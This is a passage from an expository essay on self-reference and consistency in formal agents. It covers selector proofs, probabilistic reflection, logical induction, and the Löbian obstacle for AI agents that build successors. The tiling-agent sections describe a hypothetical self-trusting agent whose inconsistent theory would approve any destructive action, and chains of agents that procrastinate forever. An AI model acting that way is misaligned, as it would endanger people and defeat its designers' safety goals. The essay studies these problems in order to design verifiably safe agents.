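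PA proves each of these statements. Artemov also requires one finite proof that covers the whole series. His *selector proof* consists of a program s and a PA proof that, for every x, s(x) is a PA proof of the statement about x. Given a derivation x, s builds a proof that the last line of x is not 0 = 1, using a truth definition that covers the formulas in x, as in Pudlák's short proofs of bounded consistency. Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency.

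This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because PA still does not prove Con(PA). In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) calls a selector proof compact if PA can show that all the proofs it produces use axioms from one fixed finite part of PA. For each such part, PA can prove that everything derivable from it is true, so a compact selector proof of the series would let PA prove Con(PA). Gödel's theorem therefore rules out only compact proofs. Artemov's proof is not compact, because more complex derivations require more induction axioms.

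Artemov defends the schema by pointing to nonstandard structures, such as models of PA + ¬Con(PA). The "proofs" of 0 = 1 in them are not real proofs, so he thinks Con(PA) is stronger than consistency requires. This is not a convincing reason to reject Con(PA), because on its intended reading Con(PA) is also only about 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is true exactly when every statement in the series is true. The nonstandard structures show only that PA cannot derive Con(PA).

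Others have questioned whether the result is new. Heck (2019), in a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list titled *Provability of Consistency*, pointed out that every proof in PA belongs to some IΣn, and that PA proves each IΣn consistent. Heck also objected that the argument needs a different truth definition for each level of complexity, so PA cannot carry it out as a single proof. Artemov's selector proof answers this objection, because PA only has to prove that the program always writes down a suitable truth definition. Another message to the list, *Forward*, called the view tenable but not new, and suggested that people are reluctant to treat a schema with infinitely many instances as a finitistic proof.

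A more serious difficulty is that a selector proof can establish almost nothing. Consider a program that checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x doesn't, the program writes out the calculation that shows this. If x does, the program uses that proof to derive the statement that x doesn't, since everything follows from a contradiction. PA can prove that this program always succeeds, but the program would work just as well for an inconsistent theory.

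*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) shows that a theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). If W is T itself, this is the tautology Con(T) → Con(T), so every such T has a selector proof of its own consistency. The criterion also shows that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had independently noticed. PA does have one for PA plus slow consistency.

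Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, replies that a selector must come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency, which the trick program does not. He notes that defenders of the usual view also need an informal judgement to prefer Con(PA) to Rosser's version. The comparison is fair, but it means that the evidence for consistency comes from the informal argument that the axioms used in each derivation are true, not from the formal selector proof.

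### Knowing one's code or knowing one's truthfulness

An agent might also not know which theory describes it. Logicians study this by adding an operator K to arithmetic, where Kp means "I know p". In *epistemic arithmetic*, the agent knows the axioms of PA and the logical consequences of what it knows. It also satisfies Kp → p and Kp → KKp, and knows that it does. Since it knows K⊥ → ⊥, it knows that it is consistent.

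William Reinhardt asked whether such an agent could be a machine and know which one. His formal version states that, for every formula φ(x), there is a program e such that the agent knows that e lists exactly the numbers x for which it knows φ(x). Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, notes that Reinhardt proved this inconsistent with epistemic arithmetic. We can see why by letting φ(x) be "program x never lists x":

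1. The agent knows that program e lists e if and only if it knows φ(e).
2. The agent knows that it is truthful, so it knows that if it knows φ(e), program e never lists e.
3. It follows that if program e lists e, then it does not. The agent can carry out this reasoning, so it knows φ(e).
4. By step 1, program e lists e. But φ(e) is true, because the agent knows it, so program e never lists e.

A weaker claim is that the agent knows that some program lists the numbers x for which it knows φ(x), but need not know which program. Reinhardt conjectured that this claim is consistent with epistemic arithmetic, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. Carlson's machine knows that it is truthful, and therefore that it is consistent. It avoids the contradiction because it does not know its own code, so it cannot translate K into a formula of arithmetic and apply the diagonal lemma. It also does not know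 which sentence of arithmetic expresses its consistency. This makes precise Chalmers's suggestion that a thinker might not know which formal system describes him.

Alexander constructed a machine with the opposite limitation. It knows its own code and satisfies Kp → p, but it does not know every instance of Kp → p. For each number n, he wrote a set of axioms that includes PA, the laws of K other than Kp → p, and the claim that program n lists exactly what the machine knows. By Kleene's theorem, there is an n for which program n lists exactly the consequences of these axioms. The axioms are then true of the machine that knows exactly those consequences. It also cannot know that it is consistent, because knowing its code lets it express K in arithmetic, and K satisfies the derivability conditions.

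Alexander also describes groups of machines that all know one another's exact codes. If the machines are arranged in a computably listed order with no infinite descending sequence, each machine can know that all the machines below it are truthful, just as an agent that adds a predecessor axiom can trust its earlier theory. No such group exists if the order has an infinite descending sequence and the machines know some basic facts about computable ordinals.

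## Betting on consistency with probabilities

An agent can also assign Con(T) a probability without changing its axioms or its notion of proof. It can then act on the belief that T is consistent without being certain of it. In *Incompleteness ex machina*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that human mathematicians also lack absolute certainty that the formal systems they use are consistent.

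### The ticket and its price

A probability can be read as a price. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if Con(T) is true and nothing otherwise. An agent that gives Con(T) probability 0.9 will buy the ticket for less than 90 cents and sell it for more.

If T is inconsistent, a search through its proofs eventually finds a contradiction, and this ticket becomes worthless. If T is consistent, the search never ends, so the holder can never collect the dollar. An agent that cared only about cash would therefore pay nothing for the ticket, however sure it was that T is consistent. The price reflects the agent's belief only if the agent values an unsettled ticket by what it would be worth if Con(T) were true. A ticket on Con_T(n), the claim that no proof in T with n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction, avoids this problem because a finite search settles it either way.

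The laws of probability do not fix the price of a bet on Con(T) either. A theory is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence. A probability assignment P is *coherent* with T if it comes from spreading probability over complete, consistent theories that extend T. Every theorem of T then has probability 1, and every sentence that T refutes has probability 0. If T is Σ1-sound, both T + Con(T) and T + ¬Con(T) are consistent. Putting probability 0.9 on a complete, consistent extension of the first and 0.1 on one of the second gives P(Con(T)) = 0.9. Changing these weights can give any other price from 0 to 1.

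With some consistent theories, an agent must assign the wrong probability to its own consistency. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so an agent with this theory must assign probability 0 to its own consistency.

Coherence also connects the prices of successive predecessor axioms. If T1 = T + Con(T), the consistency of T1 implies the consistency of T, so Con(T1) cannot cost more than Con(T). If Con(T1) costs 0.85 and Con(T) costs 0.9, the agent assigns probability 0.05 to T being consistent and T1 inconsistent.

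### Why 99% confidence does not trigger Löb's argument

Suppose we count the agent as believing p if P(p) is at least 0.99. If it believes both p and p → q, there is at most a 0.01 chance that p is false and at most a 0.01 chance that p → q is false. When both are true, so is q, so P(q) is at least 0.98. It can be exactly 0.98, as in this example:

| p | q | Probability | Is p → q true? |
|---|---|---|---|
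| true | true | 0.98 | yes |
| true | false | 0.01 | no |
| false | false | 0.01 | yes |

Here p and p → q each have probability 0.99, but q falls below the threshold. The second derivability condition therefore fails, and so does Löb's proof, which uses it repeatedly. The losses can also add up, so after fifty successive uses of modus ponens, each with a new premise of probability 0.99, the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.49.

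Raising the threshold to 1 − ε reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, because q is then guaranteed only a probability of at least 1 − 2ε. For an argument of fixed length, a small enough ε makes the total loss as small as we like. But the second condition holds in general only when the threshold is exactly 1.

This blocks Löb's proof, but self-reference can still cause problems. Suppose T's language has a symbol P for the agent's own probabilities, so that P('p') denotes the agent's probability for p. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence k that T proves equivalent to P('k') < 0.99. Suppose also that the agent always correctly believes either that a given sentence meets the threshold or that it doesn't.

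- If P(k) is at least 0.99, the agent believes this, so it believes ¬k. Then P(k) is at most 0.01.
- If P(k) is below 0.99, the agent believes this, so it believes k. Then P(k) is at least 0.99.

Both cases are contradictory, and neither uses the second derivability condition. The agent therefore cannot have perfect knowledge of its own probabilities.

### Probabilistic reflection

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed how accurate this knowledge can be. They worked out the result around the time of a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. They wanted AI systems to be able to trust successors that use the same mathematics. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

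Their reflection principle, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, explains informally, applies to every sentence p and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(p) < b, then P(a < P('p') < b) = 1.

The agent therefore knows its own probabilities to any finite precision, though not always exactly. Conversely, the principle implies that if the agent gives any positive probability to a ≤ P('p') ≤ b, then a ≤ P(p) ≤ b.

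The inequalities in the principle have to be strict, as Yudkowsky's example shows. Let k now be equivalent to P('k') < 0.3.

- If P(k) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain that it was, so P(k) would be 1.
- If P(k) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, so P(k) would be 0.
- If P(k) is exactly 0.3, the agent is certain that P('k') lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it need not be certain whether P('k') is below 0.3. It can give that possibility probability 0.3, as required.

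With ≤ in place of <, the agent in the third case would be certain that P('k') is at least 0.3, so P(k) would be 0 and no consistent value would remain. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one of the principle's creators calls the loss of exactness from using < modest, and compares it to how he never relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers when programming.

For a threshold of 1, let k be equivalent to P('k') < 1. If P(k) were less than 1, the principle would make the agent certain of this and therefore certain of k, so P(k) must be 1. The agent is then certain of k, and therefore also certain that it is not certain of k. Smullyan would call it peculiar, but it does not contradict itself. Löb's proof still fails because certainty satisfies the second derivability condition but not the first.

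The reflection principle also does not settle sentences analogous to Henkin's sentence, which T proves by Löb's theorem. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a 2014 blog post, looks for a probabilistic version of the theorem to analyse the sentence "This sentence is probably true." If "probably" means with probability above 0.5, the reflection principle allows the sentence to have probability 0, 0.5 or 1.

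### Why such an assignment exists

The proof that some assignment satisfies the principle resembles the use of fixed points in game theory:

1. Take all the assignments coherent with T in the language with the new symbol. An average of two of them is also coherent, and so is the limit of any convergent sequence of them.
2. For each assignment P, let F(P) be the set of coherent assignments Q that are certain of every true statement of the form a < P(p) < b, with the new symbol standing for P. There is always such a Q, because T's axioms do not mention the symbol and so cannot conflict with these statements.
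3. F(P) contains the averages of its members. If P changes slightly, a strict inequality that was true of it remains true, which gives F the continuity needed in the next step.
4. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some P belongs to F(P). This P is certain of the correct statements about itself.

No program can compute a coherent P, even approximately. Such a program could separate the theorems of T from the sentences T refutes by checking whether each sentence's approximate probability is above or below one half. No program can separate them if T is consistent and contains PA.

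The principle also does not determine the probability of Con(T). If T is Σ1-sound, we can require P(Con(T)) to be 0.9, or any other value, and the proof still works.

More seriously, every such agent is certain of something false. Let k again be the sentence equivalent to P('k') < 1. The agent is certain that P('k') < 1, so it is certain that some number n satisfies P('k') < 1 − 1/n. But for each particular n, it is certain that P('k') > 1 − 1/n. Its certainties are therefore ω-inconsistent, like the theorems of PA + ¬Con(PA).

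One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noticed another restriction. In the theorem as stated, the new symbol cannot appear in T's axiom schemas. If T is PA, for example, the agent cannot use PA's induction axioms to reason about its own probabilities.

Another commenter showed that an agent satisfying the principle can still make a bad decision. Let g be a sentence equivalent to P('g') < 0.1, so that P(g) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if g is false and nothing if g is true, while option B pays 5. A seems to be worth 9. But an agent that evaluates each option by probabilities conditional on choosing it can be certain that it will choose B and also assign g a probability above 0.5 conditional on choosing A. A then seems worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B. The principle allows this because it does not constrain probabilities conditional on a choice that the agent is certain not to make.

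Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* takes a different approach based on Kripke's theory of truth. Some self-referential sentences get only a range of probabilities, so it may be that neither "this sentence has probability above 0" nor "this sentence has probability below 1" holds for them. In this approach, principles about the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities use a truth predicate instead of directly quoting sentences about probability.

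### A market in mathematical sentences

Coherence is too demanding for an agent with limited time. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, so every theorem of T must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, including theorems whose shortest proofs are far too long to find. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead describes an agent that revises its probabilities day by day and is coherent only in the limit.

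The agent sets prices for tickets on every sentence. Each day a process reveals more theorems of T, for example all those with proofs of at most n characters by day n. Traders see the history of prices and decide how many tickets to buy or sell. A trader counts as efficient if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The size of each order must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, a trader could buy a ticket on the sentence "My price is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, and there would be no price at which the market could settle.

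Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the settlement problem by valuing unsettled tickets. They calculate what a trader's holdings would be worth each day under every assignment of truth values that respects propositional logic and the theorems revealed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit, however long it trades, but have no upper limit. For example, if the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one ticket a day, because it would gain 50 cents with every purchase after the theorem appeared.

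A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) summarise this in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* as the requirement that no such trader with finite risk tolerance earns unbounded profits.

The 2016 paper gives an algorithm that produces a logical inductor for any computably axiomatised T. The algorithm lists all efficient traders, limits each one's losses and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those later in the list. On day n it searches for prices at which the large trader's new orders would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars under any assignment of truth values. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the orders vary continuously with the prices. The large trader's total gain is then less than one dollar. If any efficient trader could exploit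 the market, the large trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

### What the market learns about consistency

Suppose that T is consistent and that the market is a logical inductor for T. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the following results, where V is another computably axiomatised theory:

| Ticket priced on day n | Additional hypothesis | Price as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Con_T(f(n)) | f is computable | tends to 1 |
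| Con_V(f(n)) | f is computable and V is consistent | tends to 1 |
| "V_n is inconsistent" | a program lists the theories V_1, V_2, … efficiently, and all are inconsistent | tends to 1 |
| Con(T) | T does not prove ¬Con(T) | tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1 |

The first result holds even if f grows so fast that the market could not check a proof of f(n) symbols by day n. T can still prove each sentence Con_T(f(n)) by a long enough check. The sentence is short because it contains the program for f and the number n instead of the value of f(n). If the price of the nth sentence on day n were below 0.9 for infinitely many n, a trader could buy one of these underpriced tickets, wait until T proved the sentence, and then buy another. It would gain more than 10 cents each time and never risk more than a dollar, so it would exploit the market.

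The same argument works for V, since T can also prove whether a given string is a proof in V. V can be stronger than T. For example, if standard set theory is consistent, a market based on PA will come to assign high probability to the claim that set theory has no contradiction of length up to f(n), although PA cannot prove set theory consistent.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that these two results alone are not impressive. An algorithm that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would satisfy both. It would not satisfy the third, which requires the market to put a low price on the consistency of inconsistent theories by the day they come up, even if their shortest contradictions take much longer to find. To do this, the market has to find a pattern in the list of theories. The price on the consistency of a single inconsistent theory might still stay high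 for a long time.

The assumption that T is consistent is also essential. If T is inconsistent, the revealed theorems eventually contradict one another, and from then on no assignment of truth values makes them all true. Then no trader can satisfy the definition of exploitation, so every market counts as a logical inductor. The high probability that the market assigns to Con_T(f(n)) therefore cannot reassure someone who doubts that T is consistent.

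### The limiting price of Con(T)

The price of Con(T) converges because a trader could otherwise exploit the market by repeatedly buying when it was low and selling when it was high. The limit cannot be 0 because of a trader that starts with one dollar. It spends 50 cents on a Con(T) ticket when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on a second when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would collect infinitely many tickets for a total of one dollar. None would ever pay out, but as long as T does not refute Con(T), each might be worth a dollar, so the trader would exploit the market. A trader betting on ¬Con(T) in the same way rules out a limit of 1.

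The limiting probability of Con_T(n) is 1 for each particular n, but the probability that Con_T(n) holds for every n is less than 1. This is coherent because the remaining probability belongs to complete theories in which a nonstandard number codes a proof of a contradiction. The gap is as large as possible for a market based on PA + ¬Con(PA), where each bounded consistency claim has limiting probability 1 and the theory's own consistency has limiting probability 0.

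In 1964, the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed the requirement that a reasoner become certain of a universal claim as it verifies more and more instances. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can satisfy this requirement in general while remaining coherent in the limit. A different market algorithm would therefore not solve the problem for all universal claims.

In the limit, a logical inductor assigns probability 1 to exactly the theorems of T. An agent that counted only these sentences as beliefs would therefore believe the same things as the original formal agent, and Löb's theorem would limit it in the same way.

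The agent can still reason as if it had adopted a predecessor axiom, by conditioning the market's probabilities on Con(T). The resulting probabilities form a logical inductor for T + Con(T). If T + Con(T) does not refute its own consistency, the conditional probability that it is consistent also stays strictly between 0 and 1. The agent can use the axiom's consequences without committing to the axiom, because its unconditional probability for Con(T) stays the same.

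By another theorem, if a program can list an infinite sequence of sentences that are jointly consistent with T, their limiting probabilities all stay above some fixed positive number. If T is sound, the consistency statements of T, T1, T2 and so on form such a sequence, so their limiting probabilities may fall along the sequence but do not approach 0.

### Trusting later prices

A logical inductor also learns about its own prices. Suppose a program efficiently lists sentences p_1, p_2, .... If the price of p_n on day n lies between two efficiently computed bounds, and not too close to either, the inductor assigns probability near 1 to the statement that the price lies between those bounds. The required margin shrinks to 0 as n grows. This is similar to the reflection principle, but for prices that a program can compute.

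The market handles liar-like sentences similarly. Let k_n be equivalent to "The price of k_n on day n is below 0.8." The price of k_n on day n tends to 0.8 as n grows. Each price is a definite number, so each sentence is true or false, but the price is so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can profit by predicting which.

The market's trust in its own future prices concerns a later day f(n), where f is computable in time polynomial in its own value and f(n) is greater than n. By one theorem, the difference between today's price of p_n and the price that the market expects on day f(n) tends to 0. A second theorem concerns sentences whose price later rises above some threshold c. It can be stated roughly as:

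P(p_n is true and its later price is above c) ≥ c × P(its later price is above c).

For example, if the market gives probability 0.2 to the later price being above 0.95, it gives probability at least about 0.19 to the price being above 0.95 and the sentence being true. The inequality holds up to an error that tends to 0. The sentences must again be efficiently listed, and the threshold may depend on n and on past prices if it can be calculated efficiently.

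The exact theorem replaces "above c" with a quantity that rises continuously from 0 to 1 just above c. The theorem would be false without this change. Suppose p_n is equivalent to "The market's price for p_n on day f(n) will be below 0.5." If that price is 0.5 or more, p_n is false, so the market should not trust the price. But given only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, the market assigns p_n a probability of about 0.5.

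Löb's theorem does not rule out this trust, because the guarantee is approximate and does not cover exact boundaries. The trust is also relative to T. For example, a market based on PA + ¬Con(PA) trusts its future price for that theory's consistency, even though that price is wrongly close to 0.

### Speed, cost and arbitrary prices

The theorems describe what happens eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds on how soon are poor. They also show that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so every price on day 23 could be set to 0, including the price of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that must decide on a particular day therefore has no guarantee that its price for Con_T(f(n)) is reasonable that day.

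The algorithm also requires an enormous amount of computation, because it simulates more and more traders and finds each day's prices by brute-force search. It does not select which questions are worth working on. Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but impractical.

The limiting price of Con(T) is also largely arbitrary. Let κ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints Con(T) in a suitable programming language. If T proves neither Con(T) nor its negation, the limit lies between C × 2^(−κ) and 1 − C × 2^(−κ), where C is an unknown positive constant. If κ is 100, these bounds are about C × 10^(−30) from 0 and from 1, so they hardly restrict the price. The theorems do not even imply that a logical inductor for a sound theory will assign the theory's consistency a probability above 1/2.

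In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a related criterion for agents that make decisions. Their agent repeatedly chooses between options, tests efficiently computable hypotheses about which choices yield high rewards, and follows those whose predicted rewards arrive. This adds the decision-making that logical induction lacks, but the agent learns from rewards it receives, so it can learn to price tickets on Con_T(n), which a finite search settles, but not tickets on Con(T), which never pay.

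## Agents that rewrite themselves or build successors

A predecessor axiom lets an agent trust the theory it used earlier. An agent that builds a successor or rewrites its own program must instead decide whether to rely on choices that a later agent will make. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They say a design *tiles* if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, by analogy with repeating floor tiles.

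### An agent that acts only on proofs

Let G be the agent's goal, for example that nothing ever destroys the world. For any action b, we also write b for the sentence "someone performs b". The agent performs b only if it has found a proof in T of b → G. If it finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing, which we assume is harmless.

Suppose this agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It can read the successor's program, so for each action b open to the successor it can prove

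b → □(b → G).

The successor performs b only if T proves that b is safe. But to approve the successor, the agent needs b → G itself. The missing step is □(b → G) → (b → G), meaning that if the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. This is an instance of the reflection schema, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T already proves b → G. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

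The agent can still approve a successor with three possible actions if it first proves all three safe. But checking each action in advance defeats the purpose of building a successor that is better at finding proofs or that will face situations nobody has foreseen. The programmers of a strong chess program can't predict its moves, and rely instead on general knowledge of how it chooses them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff likewise require a tiling agent to approve its successor by reasoning about all the successor's actions at once, without predicting particular ones. They call this the Vingean principle.

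The agent faces the same problem if it leaves its program unchanged. Tomorrow it will still use T and act on proofs, so it needs the same justification for waiting as for building a copy.

The agent could try to remove the obstacle by adding axioms stating that whatever it proves is true, even when the proof uses the new axioms. By Löb's theorem, the resulting theory proves every sentence, including both b → G and b → ¬G for every action b, however destructive. Since the agent checks only for a proof of b → G, it will approve any action it considers for long enough. This is more dangerous than having a consistent theory that proves too little, which would only keep the agent from acting. The agent's theory also becomes inconsistent if T proves ¬Con(T) and the agent adds Con(T).

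A false axiom doesn't always do this much damage. Suppose the goal G is that nothing ever destroys the world. This means that a search through future states never finds a destroyed one. If a finite calculation can settle whether someone performs b, then b → G also means that some search never succeeds. A consistent theory proves only true sentences of this form, so even an agent that uses PA + ¬Con(PA) never proves a false one.

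### Three generations

For goals of this form, it is enough if each agent can prove that its successor's theory is consistent. Let T1 = T + Con(T) and T2 = T1 + Con(T1), and assume T is sound. A grandparent that uses T2 can then start a short chain:

| Agent | Theory | Consistency it can prove | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | T2 | Con(T1) | an agent that uses T1 |
| Parent | T1 | Con(T) | an agent that uses T |
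| Child | T | not Con(T) | no agent that uses T |

The grandparent reads the parent's program and proves that the parent will perform b only if T1 proves b → G. T2 proves that T1 is consistent, and therefore that theorems of T1 of this form are true. The grandparent concludes that every action the parent takes will be safe, and builds the parent. The parent approves the child in the same way. The child cannot approve a copy of itself. If T is PA, the child can build a successor that uses only IΣn, the part of PA with limited induction, but each later successor then uses weaker arithmetic than the one before.

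A stronger starting theory only delays the end of the chain. An agent that uses Tω, which contains the axioms of every finite stage, can prove that each Tn is consistent but not that Tω is. It must therefore choose some Tn for its successor, and the chain ends n steps later. Higher ordinals don't prevent this, because no sequence of ordinals decreases forever. Each generation also knows less than the one before, because the child lacks its parent's belief in Con(T).

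Two agents cannot avoid this by trusting each other. Suppose T proves Con(U) and U proves Con(T). T can verify U's proof of Con(T), and since T proves that U is consistent, it can also prove U's theorems of the form "this search never succeeds". Con(T) has this form, so T proves Con(T) and is therefore inconsistent.

### A chain with no last member

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered an infinite sequence of theories D0, D1, D2, ..., where each D_n consists of PA and all the axioms "if D_(n+1) proves p, then p". Each theory's axioms refer to the next theory, so the definition looks circular, but Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof, mainly by Will Sawin, that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

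The theories in this sequence are inconsistent. If we raise every index in a D0 proof by one, we get a D1 proof, and D0 can prove this. So for any sentence p that mentions no index, D0 proves that if D0 proves p, then D1 proves p, and so p is true. This is reflection for D0 itself on these sentences, so by Löb's theorem D0 proves all of them, including ⊥.

To prevent the shift, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make the trust axioms of D_n conditional on ψ(n), the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory (ZFC). If ZFC is consistent, PA can verify ψ(n) for each particular n by calculation, so every agent in the chain can use its trust axioms. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, so D0 cannot show that shifting a proof always works.

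The guarded theories are consistent, and each fully trusts the next. However, D0 can prove that if ψ(n) held for every n, the shift would work and lead to a contradiction. D0 therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, an agent that uses D0 would hold a false belief about set theory.

### The procrastination paradox

A different guard would not have made these theories sound. To see why, imagine an endless row of agents, one for each day, whose goal is that someone eventually presses a button. Agent n uses D_n, and each D_n proves that the halting claims D_(n+1) proves are true. If agent n finds a proof in D_n, within a generous limit on length, that a later agent will press the button, it leaves the button alone. Otherwise it presses it. D0 can now prove the following:

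1. Agent 1 either presses the button or leaves it alone.
2. If agent 1 leaves it alone, it has found a proof in D1 that a later agent will press it.
3. "A later agent will press it" is a halting claim, and D1's halting claims are true, so a later agent will press it.
4. In either case, some agent after agent 0 presses the button.

Agent 0 therefore does not press the button. Every other agent can reason the same way about the next one, so no agent ever presses it, and each theory has proved a false halting claim. Hence no program can list an infinite sequence of Σ1-sound theories in which each proves the next Σ1-sound. An agent that trusted its own theory in this way would put the task off every day, each time proving that it would do it later.

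Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from the corresponding result for 2-consistency, which is stronger than consistency and implies Σ1-soundness. No program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Montalbán and Shavrukov had independently asked whether this extends to sequences that are computable only with an oracle for the halting problem. Łełyk and Walsh generalize the question to n-consistency, where the answer depends partly on n and on how complex the sequence's definition may be.

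A similar problem arises for agents that predict one another with a *reflective oracle*, an imagined device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. In a discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one commenter points out that the agents' argument has an inductive step but no base case. The button does get pressed if the relation between agents and successors is well-founded, meaning that no chain of successors goes on forever. This could be because the universe is finite or because the first agent limits the number of successors. Another commenter doubts that agents in real life could keep leaving the task to their successors forever.

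A penalty for delay also removes the paradox. Suppose pressing the button today is worth 1, and each day of delay reduces its value by a tenth. If every agent gives waiting the same value v because it expects the next agent to wait too, then v = 0.9v, so v is 0 and pressing is better. Without a penalty the equation is v = v, which any value satisfies.

### A sound chain for goals of avoidance

The button argument relies on trust in halting claims. If each theory proves only that the next is consistent, it can trust the claim that a search never succeeds but not the claim that someone will eventually press the button. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a chain of this kind, which came from work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. With ψ(n) as before, let

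E_n = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(E_(n+1))).

If ZFC is consistent, every E_n can verify its own ψ(n) and so proves that E_(n+1) is consistent. The proof that the theories themselves are consistent starts from the opposite assumption:

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n for which ψ(n) is false.
2. PA refutes ψ(n), so the added axiom of E_n is trivial and E_n has the same theorems as PA.
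3. E_(n−1) is then equivalent to PA + Con(PA), E_(n−2) to that theory plus its own consistency statement, and so on down to E0. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.
4. ZFC has now proved that if ZFC is inconsistent, E0 is consistent. Equivalently, if E0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
5. Now step outside ZFC. If E0 were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this, and so would prove its own consistency. ZFC would then be inconsistent.
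6. So if ZFC is consistent, E0 is too. If some later E_(n+1) were inconsistent, E_n would prove both Con(E_(n+1)) and its negation, so E_n would be inconsistent as well. Since E0 is consistent, they all are.

The added axioms are therefore true, and the theories are sound. An agent that uses E_n can approve a successor that uses E_(n+1), as long as the goal is to avoid something. Fallenstein gives the example "do not destroy the world", which has the required form if a bounded computation can check whether the world still exists at time t.

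Theorems are still lost along the chain, since E_n proves everything that E_(n+1) proves and also Con(E_(n+1)), which E_(n+1) does not prove. But logicians also measure a theory's strength by its *proof-theoretic ordinal*. This ordinal never increases along the chain, and ordinals cannot decrease forever, so it stays constant from some point on. Fallenstein conjectured that it is constant from the start.

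The designers also have to believe that ZFC is consistent, which PA cannot prove. A variant weakens this assumption by letting ψ(n) state that n does not code a contradiction in E0. The designers then need to believe only that the theories PA, PA + Con(PA) and so on are all consistent.

### An unknown number of safe steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *parametric* construction lets every generation use the same theory. It adds to PA a symbol r for a number that the theory does not specify. Call the theory P. For each formula p(r), it has the axiom:

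If r > 0 and P proves p(r), then p(r − 1).

If r is 0, these axioms are trivially true. Suppose they are all true when r is n. Then everything P proves is true when r is n, which is what the axioms state when r is n + 1. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of r, so P is consistent.

Suppose each agent performs an action only if P proves that it will cause no harm for the next r steps. A parent can then approve a child that follows the same rule:

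1. If r is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If r is greater than 0, the child's proof guarantees only that its action will cause no harm for r − 1 steps.
3. Building the child takes one harmless step, so there is no harm for r steps in total.

Someone outside the system can choose r as large as they like and conclude that the whole line of agents is safe for that many steps. The agents cannot conclude this because P does not prove that r is greater than 0. As far as any agent can prove, its guarantee may cover no steps. It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe a theory about a number with no definite value. The construction avoids procrastination, since an agent that had to ensure that someone pressed the button within r steps could not rule out r = 0 and would have to press the button immediately.

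### Weaver's assertibility predicate

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver adds an "assertible" predicate to PA. An agent may act when it is assertible that the action is safe. The system can prove that its own theorems are assertible, so an agent can conclude that any action its successor proves safe is assertibly safe.

The system avoids Löb's theorem because it lacks the general principle that whatever is assertible is true. It also uses intuitionistic logic for assertibility, so it does not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. We can see why from the sentence L, "This sentence is not assertible." In Weaver's system a sentence implies its own assertibility, so if L were true it would be assertible, which L denies. The system therefore proves that L is false. It can also prove that if L were assertible,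 a contradiction would be too. If the system assumed that every sentence is either assertible or not, it could prove from the falsehood of L that L is assertible, and therefore that a contradiction is assertible.

This approach gives a weaker guarantee. The parent can prove that its successor's actions are assertibly safe, but it has no general way to conclude that they are safe. Someone outside the system who trusts it can draw that conclusion.

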